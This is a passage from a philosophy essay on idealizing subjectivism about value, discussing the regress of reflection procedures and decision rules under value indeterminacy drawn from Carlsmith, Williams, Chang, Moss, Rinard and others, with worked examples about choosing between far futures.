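Carlsmith considers the proposal that what is valuable, relative to you, is whatever ten copies of you would want after thinking for a thousand years. To guard against mistakes, no copy may take a step unless ten more copies would endorse it after thinking about it for a thousand years. One could equally ask for a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of supervisors. Carlsmith compares this escalation to a contest to name the largest number. He imagines an army of ghostly copies of himself, none of whom can move until a supervisor arrives, while the supervisors wait for supervisors of their own.

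For any process he specifies, he can think of another that seems less likely to rest on a mistake. This is a problem because an idealizing subjectivist wants the output of the process to *make* things valuable. He isn't worried about the time and effort all this checking takes, or about the lack of certainty at the end, and he could easily find a process that he would trust more than his present self.

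The regress is a more serious threat than the higher-order vagueness of "heap" because it could leave no clear cases of admissible procedures. Even with higher-order vagueness, a million grains are clearly a heap. No similar regress arises for "heap", since the admissibility of a 37-grain cutoff doesn't depend on another cutoff, and no cutoff is an improved version of it.

How much damage it does depends on what admissibility requires. Let *c*₀ be a procedure that nobody checks, *c*₁ the same procedure with one round of checking, *c*₂ with two, and so on without end. There are at least three rules that a judge could adopt:

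- **Only the best version counts.** There is no best version, since each has a better-checked successor. P is then empty, and every future is trivially both determinately good and determinately bad.
- **Every version counts.** A future is determinately good only if all of them, including the unchecked *c*₀, rate it as good.
- **Later versions overrule earlier ones.** A future is determinately good if, from some round onwards, every version rates it as good.

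Suppose one future is bad at every round, a second is good for the first three rounds and bad at every round after that, and a third switches between good and bad forever. If every version counts, the first future is determinately bad and the other two are indeterminate. If later versions overrule earlier ones, the second is also determinately bad, but the third is still indeterminate.

An admissible procedure legitimately improves the judge's attitudes. It can do this even if a better procedure exists, just as a careful measurement of someone's resting heart rate is useful even though the clinic could always repeat it. The regress would defeat the approach if an admissible procedure had to be beyond improvement, but admissibility does not require that.

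Each new round of checking may also not be an improvement, because checking changes the judge. Carlsmith's lone ghost is still recognizably Joe, but a hierarchy of supervisors who have deliberated for a million years is much closer to the ghost civilization that he hesitates to trust. Past some point, another round may remove fewer mistakes than it introduces, if "mistake" still means anything for judges so different from Joe. That point is vague in the ordinary way, with no exact round at which it occurs, but the early rounds come before it.

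This is also a reason to count every version up to the point where admissibility becomes indeterminate, since letting later versions overrule earlier ones assumes that more checking is always better. Counting them all leaves the judge with fewer verdicts, but the judge doesn't have to say which round is decisive. If all the versions agree, nobody needs to finish the series. Carlsmith notes that a group can be unsure which voting system to use and still unanimously reject the one under which everybody loses horribly.

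I don't think this would satisfy someone who hoped idealized values would have the authority that objective values are supposed to have. They will still ask why we may stop checking before we reach the procedures whose admissibility is indeterminate, and the only answer is that the checking has to stop somewhere if the result is to be relative to *this* judge. Carlsmith concludes that part of the answer has to come from choice, but on the supervaluationist approach the judge has to make that choice only for the futures on which the doubtful procedures disagree with the rest.

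The number of such futures depends on the judge. B would be one of them only if, at some round, careful checkers who had started from the judge's own attitudes came to approve of miserable labour. That is possible, but nothing in the regress makes it likely. A is in a weaker position because, although every procedure close to the judge approves of A, p7 condemns it, and each further round of checking takes the judge a little nearer to p7.

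## What an indeterminate verdict means and how to act on it

Suppose a judge is comparing future A, which has strange but flourishing descendants, with future C, which has an intricate culture but nobody conscious. C scores higher under p1 and A scores higher under the other three procedures, so it is indeterminate which is better, but the judge still has to pick one.

How the judge should act depends partly on what the disagreement among the four procedures means. There may be no fact about which future is better. One procedure may be right, though the judge doesn't know which. Each ranking may be true relative to its own procedure, with no further question about which ranking is correct. Or it may be up to the judge to settle which future is better by choosing.

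### Four readings of the disagreement

The supervaluationist definitions fit most naturally with the view that there is no fact of the matter, at least for an idealizing subjectivist, who has nothing beyond legitimate reflection to decide between A and C. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams points out that this view makes some ordinary attitudes seem out of place, since someone who knows there is no fact about a question seems to have nothing to wonder about and no reason to gather evidence.

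But the philosopher Ruth Chang argues against the idea that conflicts of value are cases of indeterminacy. She imagines Jack, who has to put Herbert, a borderline case of baldness, into either the "bald" or the "not bald" pile. Jack picks one and thinks no more about it, whereas someone who has chosen between conflicting values still wonders whether the choice was right.

In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams answers that nothing important depends on Herbert. He imagines that Alpha is about to enter a machine that will scramble her mind and body until it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, is Alpha. A broker gives Alpha some luxuries, and somebody must do forced labour in return. Alpha can choose either Omega or Beta to do it. Beta is definitely someone else, and would work half as hard for half as long. If Alpha is Omega, she ought to do the labour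 for her own luxuries. If she isn't, choosing Omega imposes the heavier burden on a stranger for no reason. Nothing settles which is true, but it would be callous for Alpha to flip a coin and forget about it.

Williams also explains that the worry persists because Alpha, whatever she decides, uses a process that could just as easily have led her to the opposite choice. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams compares this process to an unreliable coffee machine, which can still make a great cup of coffee. A judge who chose between A and C in this way would have the same reason to feel uneasy, even if there were no fact to be wrong about.

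Someone who takes the worry at face value may prefer to say that one procedure is right and the judge doesn't know which. Timothy Williamson's epistemicism shows how such a fact could stay hidden. It holds that a row of colour patches that starts with blue has a last blue patch, whose position depends on how the whole community uses the word "blue". Someone who guesses that it is number 545 might be right, but slightly different usage would have put the boundary elsewhere, so the guess could easily have been false and isn't knowledge. If ignorance about reflection procedures is similar, the judge needs no special theory of choice, because theories of how to act under uncertainty already exist.

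This reading suits someone who believes in values independent of all attitudes, but an idealizing subjectivist still has nothing that could make one procedure right. Williams adds that epistemicism has particular difficulty explaining why moral concepts are so stable. He prefers a view he credits to Elizabeth Barnes and others, on which the world itself can be unsettled but the right response is still ordinary uncertainty. A judge who accepted that view could weigh the procedures by credence (degree of belief) without assuming there is a hidden fact about which one is correct.

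On the relative reading, C is better relative to p1 and A is better relative to p2, much as a train can be moving relative to the platform and at rest relative to its passengers. On this reading, someone who knew every score under every procedure would know everything about the value of these futures. Idealizing subjectivists already accept that value is relative in a similar way to different judges, such as us and generation 714 of the lineage civilization.

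Treating each ranking as true relative to its procedure doesn't help a single judge who has four rankings and can bring about only one future. When values are relative to different judges, by contrast, each judge can still act on their own values. The relative reading also makes it hard to see what people disagree about. Chang holds that two people who resolve the same hard choice in opposite ways really do disagree, but on this reading they could both accept that each ranking is true relative to its procedure.

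Carlsmith favours the remaining reading. He thinks ethics has to be partly "active", meaning that people create themselves by choosing and can't always discover what to value by asking what some hypothetical self would think. The best argument for this is that the hypothetical selves have to make a decision too. If information doesn't settle which desire should take priority, as in Harriet's case, anyone who reflects on the conflict eventually has to side with one. If an idealized Harriet may do this, it is odd to forbid the actual Harriet to do it and then make her follow a decision she would have made in other circumstances.

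An obvious objection is that if choosing C makes C better, the judge can't choose wrongly, so it is unclear what there is to think about beforehand. That seems too casual when the choice decides whether a galaxy will contain conscious people. Choosing can make an outcome better only where admissible procedures disagree, so no decision could make the world of miserable labour good. But where they do disagree, the objection has force, and someone who deliberates seriously about A and C will probably feel that they are trying to get something right.

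### Two trades

A sequence of choices shows how much depends on the reading. Let A′ be a version of A that scores half a point less under every procedure.

| Future | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 9 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| A′ | 7.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

The judge is on course for A and gets an offer to swap it for C. This is an improvement under p1, so the judge accepts. The judge later accepts an offer to swap C for A′, which is an improvement under p2, and so ends up with A′, which is determinately worse than A. Each swap was an improvement under some admissible procedure, but no admissible procedure supports both.

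Chang describes a "value pump" with the same structure. She concludes that even when a person may choose either of two options, the choice must restrict what they may choose later.

### Weighing the procedures by credence

A judge who thinks that one of the four procedures is right can multiply each future's score under each procedure by their credence in that procedure, then add up the results for each future. With equal credence in all four, this total is the average of the future's scores. A has the highest average, 5.5, so the judge keeps A.

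If the judge has credence *q* in p1 and divides the rest equally, the expected advantage of A over C is

5(1 − *q*) − *q* = 5 − 6*q*,

because A beats C by an average of five points under the other three procedures and loses by one under p1. The judge should therefore swap A for C only if *q* is at least 5/6. In that case C also has an expected score at least half a point above that of A′, so the judge should refuse the second swap. As long as the credences stay the same, nobody who follows this rule makes both trades.

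Like averaging, the rule needs a common unit for the procedures. Multiplying every score under p1 by twenty would make equal credence favour C, but no fixed choice of units would lead from A to A′.

Williams has a more basic doubt about the rule. Someone unsure whether pressing a button will cause headaches or produce a good meal is uncertain about facts, and should weigh the outcomes by their likelihood. But someone can know exactly what life in a perfect virtual world is like and still be unsure whether it is a good life. Williams thinks this second kind of uncertainty, which is about values, is irrelevant to what a person ought to do. On his view, a judge should choose C if p1 is the right procedure and A if one of the others is, whatever the judge's credences. Since the futures here are fully described, all the uncertainty about them is about values, so if Williams is right, the judge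 can't use the hidden-fact reading to decide between them.

### Choosing arbitrarily and sticking to it

If there is no hidden fact, the judge needs a rule for indeterminacy itself. The most developed proposal is in Williams's *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014). He begins with a rule called Caprice, under which an act is permissible if it is best on at least one way of resolving the indeterminacy. If each procedure counts as one resolution, the judge may keep A, which is best under p2, p3 and p4, or take C, which is best under p1. Williams adds a second rule, Randomize, under which the judge chooses at random, and each option's chance matches the share of resolutions that favour it. The judge would then keep A with probability ¾ and take C with probability ¼.

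The judge may take either option because neither is open to neutral criticism. A critic who says that the judge should have kept A is relying on p2, p3 or p4 against p1, and so takes a side on the indeterminate question. Williams calls this permission "weak". It means that nobody can show the judge chose wrongly without making an equally groundless choice, but it doesn't imply that the judge chose correctly.

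If the judge applied these rules afresh to each offer, there would be a ¼ chance of accepting the first swap and then a ¾ chance of accepting the second, so a 3/16 chance of ending with A′. Williams prevents this by making each choice binding. He imagines a scoreboard that starts with every resolution. Each act removes the resolutions on which it was impermissible, and later choices must be best on one that remains. Swapping A for C removes p2, p3 and p4. Under p1, the only resolution left, C is better than A′, so the judge must refuse the second swap. The judge therefore has a ¾ chance of ending with A and a ¼ chance of ending with C.

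The same rule describes how a judge might draw a line through the thousand generations of the lineage civilization, whose first bad generation was 120, 250, 400 or 600 depending on the procedure. A judge who considers the generations in order has a ¾ chance of still calling the civilization good at generation 120, and doing so eliminates r1. The chance is ⅔ at generation 250 and ½ at generation 400, and at generation 600 the judge must call it bad. Each threshold has an overall ¼ chance of becoming the judge's line, but a judge who has called many generations good feels some pressure to keep doing so. Williams thinks this fits how people behave when they classify a row of colour patches from red to orange. However, people who finally switch to "not red" often go back and relabel the last few patches, which his model does not predict.

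Binding can seem too strong because a judge who once took C by chance must follow p1 from then on, even in choices about other galaxies. One arbitrary decision could therefore determine the character of many worlds. The chances in Randomize depend on how the judge counts procedures, as majorities did, so splitting p1 into near-duplicates would raise the chance of taking C. Caprice doesn't have this problem, but it includes no method for picking among the permissible options.

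### The price of waiting

Williams also discusses a puzzle from Adam Elga about postponing a choice. Suppose that waiting a year to choose between A and C would raise the chosen future's score by 0.1 under every procedure. The judge knows that they will choose at random next year, so under p1 waiting is worth ¼ × 9 + ¾ × 8 + 0.1 = 8.35, which is less than the 9 points for taking C now. Under p2 it is worth 3.6, less than the 5 points for keeping A now. It also scores lower than keeping A under p3 and p4. Waiting is therefore worse than one of the current options under every procedure, even though the judge would have the same two options next year and gain an extra 0.1.

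This result would be awkward for anyone who wants to keep options open while procedures disagree, as Yudkowsky suggested doing in the remark about extrapolating a single person. Williams agrees that the judge should wait. One of his solutions is to have each resolution recommend a complete plan for every situation the agent might meet. The plan for p1 is to wait and then take C, and the plan for each of the others is to wait and then keep A. The judge should wait because all the plans begin with waiting.

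He finds another solution, *mind-making*, attractive but more controversial. On this view, choosing under indeterminacy means forming a real but arbitrary belief about the question. Before the choice, the judge assumes that they will act rationally next year, which under p1 means taking C. Waiting is then worth 9.1 under p1 and 5.1 under p2, and it also beats an immediate choice under p3 and p4. The drawback is that, under p1, the judge must be certain of doing something that they know has only a ¼ chance of happening.

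Under mind-making, choosing at random differs from tossing a coin. A coin weighted to give the same chances, with the same bonus of 0.1, would still score only 8.35 under p1 and 3.6 under p2, because the judge makes no later choice that could be rational. Williams therefore holds that the judge should wait and choose, but must not toss the coin. He admits that this preference for making one's own decisions is puzzling, but sees no argument that it is wrong.

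Mind-making resembles Carlsmith's open choice because in both, the judge settles the question without a deciding reason. But for Williams, it remains indeterminate whether the judge's resulting belief is accurate, whereas on the open-choice reading, the decision itself gives the chosen values their authority.

### One moment at a time

Sarah Moss rejects the idea that earlier choices bind later ones. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (2015), she argues that rationality has no essentially diachronic norms, that is, norms about how a person's attitudes and actions at different times fit together. Whether an action is rational depends on what the person is like when they act. She therefore objects to Williams's theory and defends alternatives that assess each moment separately.

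On such a view, the judge may make both trades. When the second offer arrives, A is no longer available, and A′ is better than C under three of the four procedures. The judge could have had A, but the second trade can still be reasonable, just as someone who regrets buying a house may reasonably sell it at a loss.

The view becomes more attractive when we compare two judges with the same procedures. One swapped A for C, and the other had C from the start. They now face the same offer with the same information, but Williams forbids the first to take A′ and allows the second to take it. If the first judge has forgotten the earlier swap, it is hard to see what could make that difference.

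The main argument against Moss uses a pair of bets from Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. One bet pays $15 if it doesn't rain tomorrow and costs $10 if it does. The other, offered immediately afterwards, pays $15 if it rains and costs $10 if it doesn't. Somebody with no precise degree of belief about rain might see nothing wrong with refusing either bet, but refusing both means giving up a guaranteed $5. Elga concludes that rational degrees of belief must be precise. *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* agrees with him that refusing both would be "a stupid thing to do", given that the person learns nothing and has no new insight between the offers.

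Moss's position is strongest when the judge has come to see things differently between the two trades, as the person who sells the house has. It is weakest when the judge knows from the beginning that both offers are coming, because the judge can then compare making both trades with making neither, and every procedure ranks making neither higher.

For far futures, different people might make the trades, centuries apart. It seems unfair to make all later generations follow p1 because someone long ago happened to choose C. But if each generation is free to choose again, a civilization can move from A to A′ through choices that were each permissible at the time. Moss can accept this, since a loss spread over time need not involve irrationality at any one time. People who care about the result may still want institutions that record what earlier generations gave up.

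### Permissible, impermissible or neither

Rinard (2015), in *A decision theory for imprecise probabilities*, applies supervaluation to permissibility. When an agent's beliefs are best described by a set of probability functions instead of a single one, she treats each function as one way of making those beliefs precise. An act is determinately permissible if it is permissible according to every function in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is impermissible according to every function. Otherwise, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. Rinard thinks people have overlooked this view because they assume that a decision theory must classify every act as either permissible or impermissible.

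*A Modified Supervaluationist Framework for Decision-Making* (Karge, 2021) applies its theory to Elga's bets. Taking the first bet has a higher expected value than refusing it if the probability of rain is below 0.6, and taking the second does if that probability is above 0.4. If someone's probability functions assign rain values ranging from 0.1 to 0.8, it is indeterminate whether refusing either bet is permissible. But refusing both is determinately impermissible, because accepting both is $5 better on every function.

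The two trades work the same way with procedures in place of probability functions. It is indeterminate whether swapping A for C is permissible, and likewise for swapping C for A′. Making both swaps is determinately impermissible, because keeping A scores higher under every procedure. Under p1 only the second swap is a mistake, and under the other procedures only the first is. On Rinard's approach, it is therefore supertrue that exactly one swap was a mistake, although neither determinately was. Neither Williams nor Moss can state this consequence so simply.

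This describes the judge's position accurately, but it gives little help to a judge who has already accepted C. The whole sequence is impermissible, but it is still indeterminate whether to take the next step. Williams objects that, on Rinard's account, what to do under indeterminacy is itself indeterminate. Rinard could reply that no theory should invent an answer where there isn't one. That is a fair defence of her account of permissibility, but a judge who accepts it still needs some way to choose.

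Rinard's and Williams's views can both forbid a compromise that is nearly best under every procedure. Consider a future M that scores 8.9 under p1, 4.9 under p2, 5.9 under p3 and 2.9 under p4. M comes within a tenth of a point of the best available future under every procedure, but C beats it under p1 and A beats it under the rest. Because M is never best, Caprice forbids it, and on Rinard's account it is determinately impermissible. Yet with equal credence in the procedures, M has the highest expected score, 5.65. *Should you go with your best guess?* describes a more permissive rule for sets of probability functions, called *maximality*, under which one act is preferred to another only if it has higher expected utility on every function. The corresponding rule for procedures allows M, because no single alternative beats it under all four, but rules out A′ whenever A is available.

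Seamus Bradley, whom Karge discusses, raises a related objection to Rinard. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue", because they are avoiding unknown odds. No single probability function supports both preferences, so Rinard's theory makes the combination determinately impermissible. Karge tries to fix this by treating the probability functions as voters. An act is permissible if it gets more votes than any other, and if no act wins, the permissibility of each is indeterminate.

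Voting helps with the urn but can fail to rule out an inferior future. In the earlier voting cycle, C came first under p1, A under p2, and D (the static world) under p6. If the judge can choose among A, C, D and A′, these three procedures give A, C and D one vote each, so no option wins. This leaves it indeterminate whether choosing A′ is permissible, even though A is available and scores higher under every procedure. A rule for indeterminacy should at least exclude that choice, and maximality does.

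Maximality still permits both swaps if the judge applies it to one offer at a time. A judge who knows that both offers are coming can apply it to whole plans, which rules out making both swaps. If the second offer comes as a surprise, the judge needs either Williams's scoreboard or Moss's willingness to live with the loss.

### Betting on convergence

All these rules assume that the procedures really do disagree. A judge who hopes that longer reflection would remove the disagreement may prefer to wait and leave their present values out of the decision. One argument for waiting is a wager. If reflection would converge, there is a strong case that the judge should value its result, and acting before reaching it could be a terrible mistake. If reflection wouldn't converge, no answer is better than any other, so the judge loses nothing by waiting. On this argument, the judge should therefore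 act as though reflection will converge.

Lukas Gloor, who has written essays on moral anti-realism, objects that people with firm values have something to lose by waiting. Suppose someone cares above all about preventing suffering and could pay for work that prevents a great deal of it. If they instead save the money for a wiser future self, and reflection can lead to many different values, that self may care about intricate structures and spend the money on those. This is a loss by the standards of the person who waited, and the lack of convergence doesn't show that those standards were mistaken.

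Suppose that the chance of convergence is *q*, that waiting gains *g* if there is convergence, and that it loses *l* if there isn't. Waiting is then worthwhile only if

*q* × *g* > (1 − *q*) × *l*.

If someone has hardly any settled values, *l* is close to zero, so even a small chance of convergence is enough. If *g* and *l* are both 10, *q* has to be above ½. If *g* stays at 10 and *l* is 30, *q* has to be above ¾. The formula makes the comparison look more exact than it is, because the judge would measure the gain by idealized values and the loss by present ones, and there is no established common unit for the two.

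Gloor's objection shows that people with firm values risk losing by their present standards if they defer to reflection, but firm values may still be wrong. A slaveholder with firm values faces the same risk, and he ought to reflect anyway. The objection is most convincing for someone whose values have already survived a good deal of information and argument. If preventing this suffering now is better than saving the money under all of that person's admissible procedures, he or she can act without relying on convergence.

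### Expectations about an ideal self

The readings also bear on what a judge should believe. *Whose expected value?*, a post that was online by January 2026, defends a principle called *Ideal Reflection*. People in the effective altruism movement often refer to "the" expected value of a project, as if it were a fact about the world, although on the usual Bayesian view expected values depend on somebody's beliefs. The post suggests that they may have in mind the expected value that an ideal version of themselves would assign, with the same evidence but vastly better reasoning. Nobody knows what this ideal agent would think, but people can form beliefs about it. Write E for our own expectations and E* for the ideal agent's. For any two quantities X and Y, such as total welfare under two policies, the principle is:

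E[X] > E[Y] if and only if E[E*[X]] > E[E*[Y]].

So we should expect more from X than from Y exactly when we expect that the ideal agent would.

Ideal Reflection extends the original reflection principle, which tells people to adopt a belief now if they know their future self will hold it. A later version, from Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, tells them to defer to a self who has thought of more possibilities. Ideal Reflection tells them to defer to the best reasoner they could be.

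But to specify that reasoner, we have to choose a process of reflection, for instance on how to set prior probabilities, and the post cites Carlsmith's doubt that any one process is privileged. It then raises the possibility that indeterminacy in the ideal makes our own expectations more indeterminate as well. It does not develop the argument at length, but the steps are easy to supply:

1. Suppose there are two equally good ways to idealize our reasoning. One leads to an agent who expects more welfare from X, and the other to an agent who expects more from Y.
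2. If the first agent is the ideal one, Ideal Reflection tells us to expect more from X. If the second is, it tells us to expect more from Y.
3. Nothing settles which agent is ideal, so it is indeterminate which policy we should expect more from.

On the no-fact reading, we can't average over indeterminacy as we can over ordinary uncertainty. If there were one ideal agent and we were only unsure of its opinion, we could average over the opinions it might have, as the outer E in the formula does. But averaging over two candidates for the ideal agent requires a credence that each *is* the ideal one, and on this reading there is no fact for that credence to be about. Someone who accepts the hidden-fact reading can take the average and keep a definite expectation.

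The argument concerns beliefs, and the two agents could disagree even if they had the same values. For a far future, a judge may have no determinate answer to whether a policy makes A more likely than C, and also none to which of them is better. The post suggests that this pushes people towards *cluelessness*, in which they can't say whether an action will do more good than harm.

One way to resist is to reject Ideal Reflection, but the post points out that we would probably still want to defer to some imaginable reasoners, even if none of them is ideal, and would then have to say which ones. Another is to accept the principle and question how far the indeterminacy spreads. If every candidate for the ideal agent expects more from X than from Y, then so should we, whichever of them is ideal. It is hard to tell how often the candidates would agree about the distant future, because they may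 reason with hypotheses that no human has thought of.
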